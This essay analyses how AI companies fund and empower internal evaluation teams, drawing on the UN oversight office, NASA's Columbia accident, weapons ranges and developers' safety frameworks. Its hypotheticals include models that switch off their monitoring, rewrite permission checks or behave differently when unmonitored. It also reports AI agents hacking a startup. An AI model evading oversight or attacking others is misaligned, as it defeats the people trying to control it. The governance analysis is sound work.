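Something other than central funding may have made the patents broader. For example, a new chief executive who wants to enter new markets might centralise the research budget and also tell researchers to be more ambitious, and that instruction alone could broaden their patents. Similarly, firms that get more patents per research dollar may have centralised because they already relied heavily on their own inventions.

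The follow-up study reduces this problem by comparing each firm with its own past, which removes permanent differences between firms. But it can't remove the effect of a new strategy that a firm adopts at the same time as a new budget. Argyres and colleagues acknowledge that firms chose these changes for their own reasons, and don't claim to have shown causation. They also point out that broader innovation isn't always better, since it may not suit a firm's strategy.

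Patents became broader after the budget change, which is some evidence that funding mattered. But a new strategy would also take years to affect patents, so it could explain the same order. A convincing test would need firms that changed their funding for reasons unrelated to their research plans, and none of these studies includes such firms.

### How far a laboratory resembles an evaluation team

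Most of the evidence also concerns research rather than development, the work that turns an invention into a product. Yang, Criscuolo and Silverman (2022) note that studies of how firms organise research and development have almost entirely ignored development. But a central evaluation team does both. Looking for signs that models hide their abilities is a lot like research, and a separate budget may well encourage a wider search. Testing a chatbot two weeks before launch is much closer to development, where the patent studies offer little guidance.

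The timescales also differ. Patents took three years or more to reflect a change in funding, and an AI developer might release ten major models in that time if the 110-day estimate holds. A company that needs to find a dangerous ability before its next launch can't wait for working relationships to change gradually.

The biggest difference is that a laboratory tries to create products, while an evaluation team may find a reason to delay or withhold one. A division that refuses to fund a promising idea may lose sales later, yet the Philips divisions still wanted to pay less for research. A product manager who declines a test may avoid a loss, so product teams probably have even less reason than the Philips divisions did to pay for work they did not request.

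Evaluators also have a harder time finding another source of money. When the Nat.Lab. couldn't get a contract for its laser work, it could make lasers and sell them, but an evaluator who suspects that her company's model will switch off its monitoring can't sell that finding to anyone else.

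## The case that ownership and authority matter more than the source of money

Someone has to read an evaluation's results and decide whether to launch, regardless of who paid for it. The fourth position on funding therefore holds that the source of money matters less than who is accountable if harm occurs and who can stop a release. Its supporters can draw on an economic theory of authority, a risk management structure common in banking, and the published policies of AI developers. Only the policies are direct evidence about AI companies, and they mostly describe what a company intends to do.

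Suppose an evaluator suspects that a coding model would switch off its monitoring. At one company, her team has a generous central budget. She runs the test, finds that the model does it in one run out of twelve, and reports this to a product manager, who launches the model anyway. At another company, product teams pay for every test, but nothing launches without the signature of a named executive who is accountable for any harm from models that evade oversight. The executive has a reason to demand the test, and the product team has to pay for it if it wants to launch. The second company is more likely to fix the fault, even though request funding ought to be bad for this kind of risk.

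Ownership helps by giving an executive a reason to ask about a risk, but only if she knows the risk is hers and would lose something if harm occurred. If she is responsible for "cyber harm", she may take this to mean customers using the model to attack other people, and never consider a model that edits its own permissions. If she expects to leave the company before any harm appears, naming her as the owner changes little.

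### The right to decide and control over the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Top executives, for example, have formal authority over their divisions' projects but often rubber-stamp them. The difference comes from information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but if the subordinate knows much more and the two want roughly the same things, the superior does better to accept the subordinate's proposal.

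In a simplified version of their model, an executive chooses between several launch plans and a product manager recommends one.

1. The executive's favourite plan is worth *B* to the company. The manager's favourite is worth *αB* on average, where *α* is above 0 and at most 1. The closer their interests, the higher *α* is.
2. The executive learns how every plan would turn out with probability *E*, and the manager does so with probability *e*. Each can improve the odds by working harder at it.
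3. If the executive is informed, she picks her favourite plan. If only the manager is informed, she accepts his. If neither is, nothing launches.

The company can expect *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*, before subtracting the cost of finding out. The model doesn't include evaluators, but an increase in *E* can reasonably represent a team that reports to the executive. Suppose *B* is 100 and *α* is 0.6.

| Situation | *E* | *e* | How often she relies on the manager's word | Expected value |
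|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evaluators | 0.2 | 0.9 | 72% | 63.2 |
| Evaluators report to the manager | 0.2 | 1.0 | 80% | 68.0 |
| Evaluators report to the executive | 0.7 | 0.9 | 27% | 86.2 |
| Evaluators report to the executive, and the manager investigates less | 0.7 | 0.5 | 15% | 79.0 |

The executive has the same formal authority in every row. Evaluators who report to her add 23 to the expected value even though they can't block anything. If they report to the product manager, they add less than 5, even if they leave him perfectly informed. So a team that measures well but can't make decisions may still change them if its findings reach someone with the authority to decide and the time to understand them. The size of the difference depends on the invented numbers, but who paid the evaluators doesn't affect the calculation.

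In the last row, the manager investigates less because a well-informed executive is more likely to overrule him. Evaluators can lose motivation in the same way, since one whose last four warnings changed nothing has little reason to spend a week on the fifth. Aghion and Tirole argue that giving a subordinate formal authority strengthens his incentive to gather information, because his superior can no longer overrule him. Giving an evaluation team the right to hold a release could therefore make it more responsive to risk on the same budget. However, the executive loses some control, and the team may hold back products that the executive would have been right to launch.

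Subordinates also gain real authority when their superiors are overloaded or decisions are urgent. An executive who approves a release every few weeks can't study each one closely, so the person who writes the recommendation largely decides. OpenAI's Mark Chen cited more frequent releases as a reason for reorganising the safety teams in July 2026. If executives there have less time per release, evaluators may gain influence, but so may the product teams that want to launch.

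The model assumes that accepting the manager's plan on trust is better, on average, than doing nothing. This is plausible for most launches but not for one that could cause a catastrophe. An executive who doesn't know enough about such a launch should refuse it. A release gate makes refusal the default until somebody produces the evidence.

### Three lines of responsibility

Banks and many other companies divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model, which puts product teams in the first line, specialists who support and challenge them in the second, and internal audit in the third. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) shows how AI developers could apply it. In the first line of a large technology company, responsibility would run from the manager of an AI product up to an executive such as the chief technology officer. The model assigns duties and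 reporting lines, but a company can use it with any of the funding arrangements.

Clear assignments should make it less likely that two teams overlook a hazard because each assumes the other is dealing with it. This may have happened in spring 2026, when an internet connection was left open during Anthropic's tests. Anthropic and the outside evaluator could each have assumed that the other had checked it. Schuett also advises against splitting ultimate responsibility between executives, since this can dilute it.

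An evaluation team can do both first-line and second-line work. Testing a product team's model and questioning the team's conclusions is second-line work. When the evaluation team builds a filter that blocks dangerous requests, it is helping to make the product, and it then has a stake in the filter's success. Schuett classifies legal teams by their power to decide, placing those responsible for ensuring compliance in the first line and those that only give advice in the second. If the same reasoning applies to evaluators, a team that decides whether a safeguard is good enough to ship has taken over part of a risk that the product team should own. The product manager may then pay less attention to that risk.

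One solution is to have safeguards tested by people who didn't build them. Internal auditors can also engage their own red team to find what everyone else missed, which Schuett counts as third-line work. He is wary of giving second-line duties to existing technical safety and ethics teams, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. He would prefer to expand a company's risk management team under a chief risk officer. But he wrote before OpenAI and Anthropic published their first safety policies in 2023, so their safety staff may see their role differently now.

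There is little evidence that the three lines model works, although 75 per cent of respondents to a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries said their organisation followed it. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. Critics complain that second-line staff often lack the skills to challenge the first line, work too close to people who seek profits, or don't realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. A company can't fix the lack of skills just by reorganising, because it has to pay for skilled people.

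### What a release gate leaves to the product team

Under request funding, a product manager decides whether to order a test and what it should involve. Once the launch depends on passing it, he can no longer decline, so it matters much less whether the money comes from his budget or from headquarters. He can still influence the test itself. Suppose that a coding assistant has to pass a cyber evaluation before launch:

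| What he can influence | How he might weaken the test | A rule that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the gate applies | He classifies the release as a minor update | Someone outside the product team classifies it |
| Scope | He provides the assistant without the tool that runs commands on a server | Evaluators test the version that customers will use |
| Timing | He hands over the final model six working days before launch | The launch date moves if the handover is late |
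| Depth | He pays for only a tenth of the computing power that the evaluators want | The central team sets the amount |

In each case, he can truthfully report that the assistant passed its cyber evaluation. He may not intend to weaken the test, since the tool may not be ready or the model may be late. The person who writes and enforces these rules therefore has more influence over the test than the person who pays for it.

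### What developers have made compulsory

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder, a capability must meet five criteria to count as a relevant risk, including that the risk is measurable. OpenAI then decides whether to approve a model based on reports about its capabilities and safeguards. Because company leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, evaluators have real authority only if the leaders rely on their reports.

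It makes sense to require that a gate cover only measurable risks, because a model can't pass or fail a test that doesn't exist. But Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that evaluators will neglect the risks that are hardest to measure. OpenAI does have separate research categories for threats it understands less well, and it develops new tests for them.

Anyone who can change the list of hazards can remove a compulsory test. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI's new version no longer counted mass manipulation among the critical risks, and that the company had previously promised not to release any model that posed more than a medium risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes and disputes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. A year later, OpenAI (2026) published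 a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which covers harmful manipulation, to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. Outside rules may therefore have led OpenAI to cover a hazard again after dropping it from its own list.

Even a compulsory test needs a clear standard for passing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter ailabwatch, describes the 2025 version as better than its predecessor but criticizes it for generally not specifying how confident OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. When the standard is unclear, the people who interpret it have much of the real authority. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

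Anthropic's process relies more on regular risk reports, which are compulsory under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July. Each report covers all publicly available models and some internal ones, and includes tests of what each model can do and how it behaves. Not every launch gets a report, but a separate analysis is compulsory when Anthropic releases a model that it judges to be significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. The company therefore decides whether this requirement applies.

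The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. Both bodies have to approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks. The Trust can also demand an outside review and has to approve the reviewers. These rules don't give evaluators a veto, and one of the two decision-makers, the chief executive, also has to bring in revenue.

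Anthropic's promise to delay a model applies only in certain circumstances, such as when the company has a significant lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may still choose to pause in other cases. The policy therefore requires risk assessments more often than it requires a pause.

The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources". The officer can also approve or reject models, which is a sensible combination because the same person can ask for more evaluators and refuse to proceed without them. But the policy doesn't define "sufficient". An earlier version suggested using 1 per cent of computing power to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. In 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a requirement to match the effort it expects from attackers. The new rule can adapt as attackers improve, but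 it is harder to check than a percentage.

The company also uses its Frontier Safety Roadmap to get resources for safety work that conflicts with immediate commercial priorities. One goal was to build the automated red-teaming system that it later compared with its bug bounty. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set the goal in February, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, and finished on 6 October. The work didn't begin with a product team's request. But Anthropic can revise its goals, as it did when it postponed its security research, so a public deadline protects work less firmly than a gate.

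Google DeepMind also has a Frontier Safety Framework. The group that tested Gemini 2.5 at major milestones kept its test material from the developers. This made it harder for the developers to influence the scope of the tests, regardless of who paid for the testing.

### Central or embedded evaluators

Evaluators' influence also depends on which team they work in. Suppose the coding assistant's engineers decide over lunch to let it restart servers. An embedded evaluator can point out the risk that afternoon, while someone in the central team may learn about it from a launch form three weeks later. The engineers may also be more open with a colleague who has helped them before, and she may persuade them to change the design without formal authority.

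However, she works for the manager who wants to launch the assistant. Even if he never pressures her, she may gradually adopt her colleagues' view of which risks are worth taking. Critics of the three lines model make the same complaint about second-line staff who work too closely with profit-seekers.

A central evaluator is more independent, but she has to persuade people to talk to her, and giving her a veto may make this harder. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate may share less information with a superior who has formal authority if their aims differ enough, because he worries about how she will use it. If their aims are close, her authority may encourage him to share more. A product manager who wants help fixing a leak of customer data will probably approach an evaluator early, even if she can delay his launch. He has less reason to tell her that the model behaves differently when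 there are no signs of monitoring, because the fix may take months and customers may never notice the fault.

Some security and privacy teams work through "champions" in product teams, enthusiastic early adopters who help introduce new practices to their colleagues, according to earlier research that Ahlawat and colleagues reviewed. A company could do the same for evaluations, with champions passing on news about products and central staff deciding whether the results are good enough. Champions shouldn't approve their own product's release, because they would still work for the product team. NASA has a similar separation, with engineers called technical authorities who can challenge a programme and don't report to its manager.

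Embedded evaluators are therefore most useful for finding faults that the product team also wants to fix. Someone independent should judge findings that would mainly protect outsiders or delay the launch. Evaluators on loan from the central team can stay independent if that team still decides their pay and promotion.

### Authority without resources

One objection is that authority means little without resources. A head of evaluation might have the power to stop any launch but only two engineers and four days to test each model. She would have to approve models she had barely examined or block almost all of them. If she blocked them, colleagues would soon ask the chief executive to overrule her, so she would probably approve most. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she would have formal authority, but the product teams would have most of the real authority because they know more about the models.

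Anthropic's experience provides some evidence for this. Its first policy required comprehensive evaluations every three months, which the company later said had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy, in October 2024, it found that it had completed its latest evaluations three days late. Some had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as choosing the best of several answers. The company thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models, but extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The requirement had kept evaluations roughly on schedule without ensuring that evaluators had time to do them well.

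Supporters of putting authority first can reply that a team with resources but no authority will write reports that nobody reads. The ethics staff in Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews often lacked authority over the products they assessed. Anthropic now has to give its full risk reports to at least 200 employees, so someone will probably read them, but those employees can't delay a launch unless someone with authority agrees.

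A senior title may not be enough either. Ahlawat and colleagues describe how technology companies appointed chief privacy officers and set up internal audits and dedicated engineering teams. But Waldman, whom they cite, concluded that companies limited privacy staff's involvement in products so much that their work ended up serving corporate surveillance. Privacy differs from catastrophic risk, but the case suggests that a team's place on an organisation chart may not show how much authority it has.

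The best argument for putting authority first is that a team can use authority to obtain resources. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work until teams could meet stricter security requirements. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that this included work on Astra, then an unreleased model, and that OpenAI now required enhanced monitoring for advanced models that use outside tools. Mia Glaese, who runs research and safety, said the affected teams would have to wait "as long as it takes to get there," according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

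*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the monitoring's computing overhead at about 20 per cent. A safety team with no authority to stop anything would have had to compete with training runs for that capacity. Researchers who can't resume training until the monitoring works have a strong reason to help find the capacity it needs.

But OpenAI imposed these requirements after its models had attacked another organisation. An evaluator who has found one strange log is in a weaker position, because few executives will stop a release over a suspicion. She first needs engineers and computing power to find out whether she is right. The power to stop a release probably matters more than who pays when the hazard is known and a test for it is compulsory. If nobody has yet tested for the hazard, though, she needs resources she can use without permission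 before anyone's authority can help her.

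## Does the payer decide what gets examined? Evidence from auditing, spaceflight and weapons testing

Examiners at several organisations have relied for decades on the units they examine for part of their money, so their resources weren't guaranteed. If payers decide what gets examined, these examiners should have left some things unexamined because a payer didn't want to pay, and fewer when somebody else provided the money. None of these organisations tests AI models, so the evidence applies to AI developers only by comparison.

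### Auditors who needed permission

The United Nations General Assembly created the Office of Internal Oversight Services in 1994 to audit, investigate and evaluate the UN's work. On paper, the office was very independent. Its head serves a single five-year term, and the Secretary-General can dismiss the head only for cause and with the Assembly's approval. Under its founding rules, the office needed no prior clearance to do its job.

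The funding rules undermined this. The office drew on the UN's regular budget and 12 other revenue streams, according to *United Nations* (2006), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines public spending for Congress. To examine one of the UN's separately run funds or programmes, the office needed permission from the manager in charge and had to negotiate the scope and price, and the manager could refuse to pay.

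Some managers disputed their bills after the work was finished. The office had billed $2 million for investigations, and 40 per cent of that was in dispute. Since 2001, fewer than half of the bodies it investigated had paid in full. The office couldn't enforce payment or appeal to anyone, and bodies that didn't pay faced no consequences. An AI company could avoid this problem by having its finance department collect internal bills, but it would be harder to remove a product manager's freedom not to order the work.

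GAO calculated that 63 per cent of the office's budget for 2006–07 came from outside the regular budget, but this overstates how much the audited bodies controlled. About three-quarters of the outside money was for overseeing peacekeeping, and the General Assembly votes on the peacekeeping budget. The rest was about $13 million, or 16 per cent of the office's total budget. GAO's follow-up, *UN Internal Oversight* (2011), gives final figures for the same two years, which put this share at 10 per cent. But each fund or programme could withhold the money for examining itself, so even this small share could leave large gaps in what the office examined. An AI company could likewise pay for 90 per cent of its evaluations centrally and still let one product team avoid scrutiny.

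### Two investigators for Iraq

The best-known refusal was in the Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to buy food and other necessities. In May 2001 the oversight office asked for two resident investigators to cover Iraq, and the UN office that ran the programme refused. Billions of dollars later turned out to have been misused. GAO concluded that letting programme heads approve the funding of internal audits had kept the auditors away from high-risk parts of the programme.

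Two investigators might not have uncovered the fraud. More money would have helped the auditors look further, but they also needed to get their findings to someone who would act on them. They had already examined some of the programme and found many of its faults, but an independent inquiry reported in 2005 that the office's annual reports to the General Assembly had left out many of those faults. Until December 2004, individual audit reports went only to the Secretary-General and the head of the audited body.

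The office also left gaps in its auditing of the UN's central administration, where no separately run programme could refuse an audit. A senior official said that staff shortages had kept it from auditing some high-risk air transport contracts for several years. These were part of a group of contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The office also had not systematically audited the Secretariat's budget office.

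In July 2006 the oversight office complained that it had to audit departments that reviewed its budget, such as the Department of Management, but it gave no examples of a department restricting its money. Whoever sets a central budget may also have something to hide. If an AI company's head of research sets the central team's budget, the evaluators may find it awkward to examine that person's decisions.

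Having many sources of money also slowed the auditors down. They couldn't move posts or funds between the regular budget and other sources, so one section could run out of travel money while another in the same division had some to spare. Moving 11 investigators' posts from New York to Vienna, closer to the bodies they examined, took repeated requests over several years. GAO found that these restrictions made it harder to redeploy staff quickly to urgent cases, such as sexual exploitation and abuse by peacekeeping personnel in Congo. The US State Department, which otherwise agreed with the report, didn't think multiple funding sources had reduced the office's flexibility.

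An evaluation team could face the same problem if six product groups each paid for two evaluators to work only on their own products. The company would have 12 evaluators, but none could move to a new hazard without the consent of the group paying for them. This would make the team less responsive to risk even if every group funded it generously.

Peacekeeping audits were easier to staff because the General Assembly had endorsed a formula of one professional auditor for every $100 million in the annual peacekeeping budget. As that budget grew, the office could justify hiring more auditors. It had more trouble doing so in areas without a formula. An AI company could tie the number of evaluators to its spending on training or the number of models it releases, so that the central team would at least grow with its workload. Someone would still have to decide what the evaluators should examine,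 because the formula only sets how many there are.

### What the UN changed

The General Assembly created an Independent Audit Advisory Committee, which began work in 2008. The committee compares the budget the oversight office requests with the one the Secretary-General proposes, then advises the Assembly directly. It has sometimes told the Assembly that the auditors needed more resources, and at other times that they had enough or too much. This makes the committee a more credible judge of the budget than either the auditors or the departments they examine.

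The committee has no such role with the governing bodies of the separately run funds and programmes. The Assembly confirmed in 2003 that the funds and programmes could choose their own oversight arrangements, and UN lawyers concluded in 2011 that the oversight office needed their consent to have a role in them. So the office still negotiated its fees with the bodies where refusal had been the problem. In 2006 it was seeking a fixed percentage of the UN's budget, paid into a trust fund, which would have ended these negotiations.

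By 2011, however, refusing to pay no longer guaranteed that a body would escape an audit. GAO identified six small bodies that gave the office no money for audits, yet the office had completed eight audits across five of them since 2006. The 14 separately run bodies that did pay had a median of 10 audits. Among them, the UN's refugee agency had 118 and the International Court of Justice had none. Size may explain much of the difference between the two groups, since a small training institute needs fewer audits than an agency working in dozens of countries.

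Officials at the oversight office also said that limited money from these bodies had not impeded their audits, because better planning had helped them direct resources to the greatest risks. The office had complained about its funding five years earlier, so it had no obvious reason to play down the problem. It had completed risk assessments for only three of its 25 main clients in 2006, but had assessed about 90 per cent of its clients by September 2008. Poor planning may therefore have caused some of the earlier gaps, and a guaranteed budget alone would not have fixed the planning.

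A larger budget also didn't guarantee that anyone would do the work. In July 2011, 19 per cent of the office's authorised posts were empty, and the figure was 30 per cent for posts investigating peacekeeping. The UN's external auditors found that staff shortages had hampered the office's planned audits in 2008 and 2009. Two of its three divisions had lacked a permanent director for more than a year, and one of those vacancies lasted five years. A previous head of the office had been in dispute with the Secretary-General, who had the final say over appointments at that level. An AI company's central team could similarly have a protected budget but be unable to use it because someone else controls hiring.

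The UN has only partly solved the funding problem. In September 2010 the US mission to the UN thought member states had largely achieved the office's financial independence, but GAO later closed its 2006 recommendation on reliable funding as not implemented. In August 2013 the General Assembly endorsed a restructuring of the investigations division that left unsettled how the regular budget would pay for investigating bodies funded mainly from other sources. GAO also closed its 2011 recommendation as not implemented, noting that the advisory committee was still concerned about fragmented funding and the office's lack of financial independence.

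### NASA before Columbia

NASA reorganised its safety work after each of its first two fatal spacecraft accidents, but continued to fund much of it through the programmes being examined. After a fire killed three astronauts on the ground in 1967, Congress required separate safety offices, but their money still came from the programmes. After the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, a presidential commission criticised NASA's "silent safety program" and called for an independent office. NASA created one at headquarters, and its head reported to the NASA Administrator. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), safety work across the agency still depended on other programmes and centres for funding.

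GAO's *Space Program Safety* (1990) found that the safety offices at NASA's field centres had budgets totalling about $124 million, more than 90 per cent of which came from the projects they oversaw or from the headquarters offices that supervised those projects. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, the headquarters safety office supplied only $1.1 million of the $13.4 million safety budget, and reserved it for specific tasks.

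The report gives one clear example of a payer limiting safety work. The head of safety at the Johnson Space Center wrote to NASA headquarters that "he who controls the funds also determines the content of the activity". Managers at Johnson said that the space station project had significantly underfunded their work and then refused their request for more money. They paid for what they called a "minimal" safety programme from a shared pool that they partly controlled. That pool worked like a reserved share, but headquarters was increasingly earmarking it for other purposes.

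Safety managers at the Goddard Space Flight Center disagreed. They said they had no funding problems, and that project managers should pay for safety because they were responsible for it. Goddard charged each project a percentage of its budget for general safety work, in addition to what projects paid directly. A standard levy is probably harder for a project to refuse than an individual request, which may help explain why Goddard's safety managers were content. According to Johnson's head of safety, every other centre wanted central funding.

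GAO recommended central funding even though it found no case in which the existing arrangement had made safety work less effective. NASA declined because it feared that project managers would leave safety decisions to headquarters if they no longer paid for the work. It also thought that having to argue for money made safety offices set priorities, and said that managing a central budget would require many more staff.

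NASA had a serious concern about project managers, and GAO answered it by separating two kinds of spending. NASA expected to spend more than $500 million on safety and quality in 1990, mostly on work by its main contractors, and GAO agreed that project managers should control most of this. GAO wanted to change only who paid for checking how well the managers did so. The $124 million for the centres' safety offices was about 1 per cent of NASA's research and development budget, so GAO saw no need for a large new staff to manage it. NASA was not persuaded, and GAO closed both of its recommendations as not implemented.

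An AI company could use the same division. A product team would pay for the filters that stop its model from helping hackers, and the central budget would pay for the people who try to break the filters. The product manager would still be responsible for building a safe product, but would not control how hard the evaluators tried to prove it unsafe.

### What nobody examined on the shuttle

In January 2003, insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the shuttle's wing. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam. It found that programmes still "bought" safety services from NASA's centres. This meant that a programme's budget affected how much safety work it could have, and that the experts' livelihoods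 depended on the programmes they were supposed to check.

The shuttle programme also influenced the scope of the work. By 2001 it no longer required a contractor, Boeing, to analyse how hazards in different parts of the shuttle might combine. Boeing studied the parts separately, which made dangerous interactions harder to spot. NASA had also granted waivers for 3,233 hazards involving parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. More than 36 per cent of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

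A payer that limits examination to what it needs for the next launch would leave gaps like these. But the Board didn't show that independently funded safety staff would have filled them, and NASA had been cutting its safety workforce and moving work to contractors for other reasons.

The most notorious refusal had even less to do with a budget. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, and programme managers refused. The managers had decided the foam strike was a maintenance problem before anyone had finished analysing it. They then expected the engineers to prove the shuttle was in danger without the images that might have shown it. The engineers needed someone with the authority to order the images, and paying them from an independent source would not have provided that authority.

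Managers knew that foam had hit shuttles before, but they had seen so many strikes without a disaster that they no longer thought of them as a threat. An AI company could make the same mistake if its models often rewrote permissions checks during tests and nothing terrible happened. Even with a large budget for evaluations, it might record the behaviour as a minor bug.

The Board did think resources mattered. It said safety staff were not an effective voice during the mission because they lacked capability and resources independent of the programme. They sat in the relevant meetings but were largely silent. Their chain of command was also confused. One official represented headquarters, the Johnson centre and the shuttle programme, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

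### Would central funding have helped?

For comparison, the Board looked at organisations with better safety records. The US Navy's submarine safety and nuclear reactor programmes both keep technical and funding authority over safety away from programme managers. The nuclear Navy had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks Air Force rockets before launch, faced no schedule or cost pressure. Those rockets had a 2.9 per cent probability of failure, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial ones.

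The comparisons make separate funding look promising, but the Board chose these organisations because they were successful. The naval reactor programme also trains its people relentlessly, encourages dissent and keeps its director for at least eight years, and the Air Force and commercial companies may have launched different rockets. We can't tell how much of either record came from the funding.

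The Board recommended that NASA change both how safety work was funded and who had authority over it. A new technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedules or costs, would control safety requirements and decide what counted as an anomaly. It alone could grant waivers, and it would independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. The headquarters safety office would also get its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

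NASA later created technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, and its rules require their funding to be independent of the programmes they check. These authorities work through the directors of NASA's centres, so they are less separate from the rest of the agency than the body the Board described.

The shuttle flew 22 more times without another fatal accident before it retired in 2011, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and if the risk had stayed at that level, the chance of completing 22 flights safely would still have been about two-thirds. NASA also redesigned the fuel tank and inspected shuttles in orbit, so even a much longer safe record would not show what the funding change had contributed.

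### Weapons test ranges

The US armed forces test weapons at large ranges that many programmes share. A range costs money even when nobody is using it, and programmes that book tests can end up paying part of this overhead. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2003, Congress told the Secretary of Defense to aim, by 2006, to have central test accounts pay the ranges' overheads and to charge each programme no more than the direct cost of its own use.

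This matters when a range has spare capacity. Suppose a range costs 600 a year to keep open, each day of testing adds 1 in direct costs, and programmes use it for 200 days a year. To recover all its costs from users, it must charge 4 a day. A programme manager who expects a ten-day test to be worth 20 won't pay 40 for it, even though the test would add only 10 to the military's costs. If the range charged only the direct costs, he would book the test for 10, and the military would be better off by 10.

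The act shows that Congress considered overhead charges a problem, but not how many tests programmes had skipped to avoid them. A separate law requires major weapons to complete operational testing under realistic conditions before full production, so the charges probably had more influence on tests earlier in development, when managers had more freedom to decide what to test and how thoroughly.

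An AI company could copy this pricing rule by paying for evaluators' salaries and testing software from a central budget and charging product teams for the extra computing power their requests use. This would reduce wasteful requests without making tests so expensive that teams avoided useful ones. The central budget would also need to pay for testing risks that no team had asked about.

The act also created a centre within the Defense Department to review whether the armed forces' proposed test budgets were adequate. Like the UN's advisory committee, it gives someone outside the examined programmes a reason to ask whether the examiners have enough money.

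### Internal auditors at large companies

The UN and NASA cases became prominent because something went badly wrong, whereas a survey of companies doesn't select for failures. *Serving Two Masters* (Abbott, Parker and Peters, 2010) used survey answers from the heads of internal audit at 134 of America's largest companies. It measured how control over the internal auditors was split between the board's audit committee and management, based on who received the auditors' reports, who could dismiss their head and who controlled their budget.

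In the survey, internal auditors spent more of their budget checking internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud, where the audit committee had more control. Managers may prefer auditors to work on making operations more efficient. The finding therefore supports the claim that auditors do more of the work their overseers want.

However, the researchers' measure combines budget control with reporting lines and the power of dismissal, so it can't show how much the budget mattered. Companies also chose their own arrangements, as in the patent studies, and a company worried about its controls might both strengthen the committee and order more checks.

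The survey also came after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made internal controls a legal priority for American companies and their audit committees. Boards have their own preferences, which may reflect what they could be blamed for. If an AI company's board controlled the central team's budget, it might favour hazards named in law over an odd behaviour that no law covered. The evaluators would be less exposed to pressure from product managers, but still might not have time to investigate the odd behaviour.

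### Separating money from authority

The UN case comes closest to isolating the effect of funding. The same office, with the same head and the same formal independence, depended on negotiated fees in some places and on money voted by the General Assembly in others. The office's culture can't easily explain why it had to bargain over one audit and not another. But the bodies that could refuse to pay could often refuse permission too. If the Iraq office had been able to exclude investigators but not withhold money, the result might have been the same.

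NASA provides weaker evidence about funding alone, because programmes controlled schedules, waivers and much of the information that safety staff needed, as well as the safety offices' money. The funding arrangement was much the same during the previous 87 flights, which landed safely, so it can't by itself explain the loss of Columbia. It may have made the agency more vulnerable in combination with other problems that grew worse over time.

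The refusal at Johnson is more useful for judging the effect of money, because a project withheld funds and the safety office had to cut back to a minimal programme. But GAO didn't find that this harmed anyone. Together, the cases are good evidence that payers can narrow an examination, and much weaker evidence that moving the money to headquarters is enough to prevent a disaster.

### The trouble with studying disasters

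Investigators usually look closely at an organisation's funding after it has failed, which can make a common arrangement look dangerous. Suppose that the examined units pay the examiners at 80 of 100 organisations, and that one organisation in ten has a disaster regardless of who pays. Investigators would find this arrangement in about eight of the ten disasters and might blame it, even though it had no effect. To find out whether the arrangement matters, they would also need to study the organisations that had no disaster.

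Hindsight can also change how people see the same organisation. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1996) reported that NASA had created an open culture that encouraged people to discuss safety concerns. Seven years later, the Columbia investigators described a culture that suppressed such concerns. NASA may have deteriorated in between, as it cut staff and handed more work to contractors. But investigators who know that a shuttle was lost will also read an ignored email differently from reviewers working before the accident.

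The bias can also work in the other direction. When a manager declines a test, the hazard may cause no harm for years, or cause harm that nobody traces back to the decision. It is therefore only mildly reassuring that GAO found no damage from NASA's funding in 1990. Evidence that reviewers gathered before a disaster, such as the refusal at Johnson, is valuable because nobody chose it with the outcome in mind.

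An AI company could collect better evidence than any of these organisations did. Its central team could record every test it proposed, who declined to provide money or access, and what happened to the model later. The Oil-for-Food refusal is known only because the auditors had asked for the two investigators. After a year or two, the company could use its central budget to fund a random selection of the declined tests and see how many found a serious fault. If almost none did, product managers were probably right to refuse.

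## What product teams in AI companies ask for and what goes unasked

Interviews with people who examine AI products inside technology companies show which tests product teams welcome and which they avoid. This evidence is more direct than comparisons with auditors and spaceflight engineers, which can only suggest how payers might limit an AI evaluation team. Most interviewees worked on fairness, privacy and other product harms, so applying the findings to tests for catastrophic risk is an inference. The studies also cover time, access and attention much more than budgets.

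### A low priority in most studies

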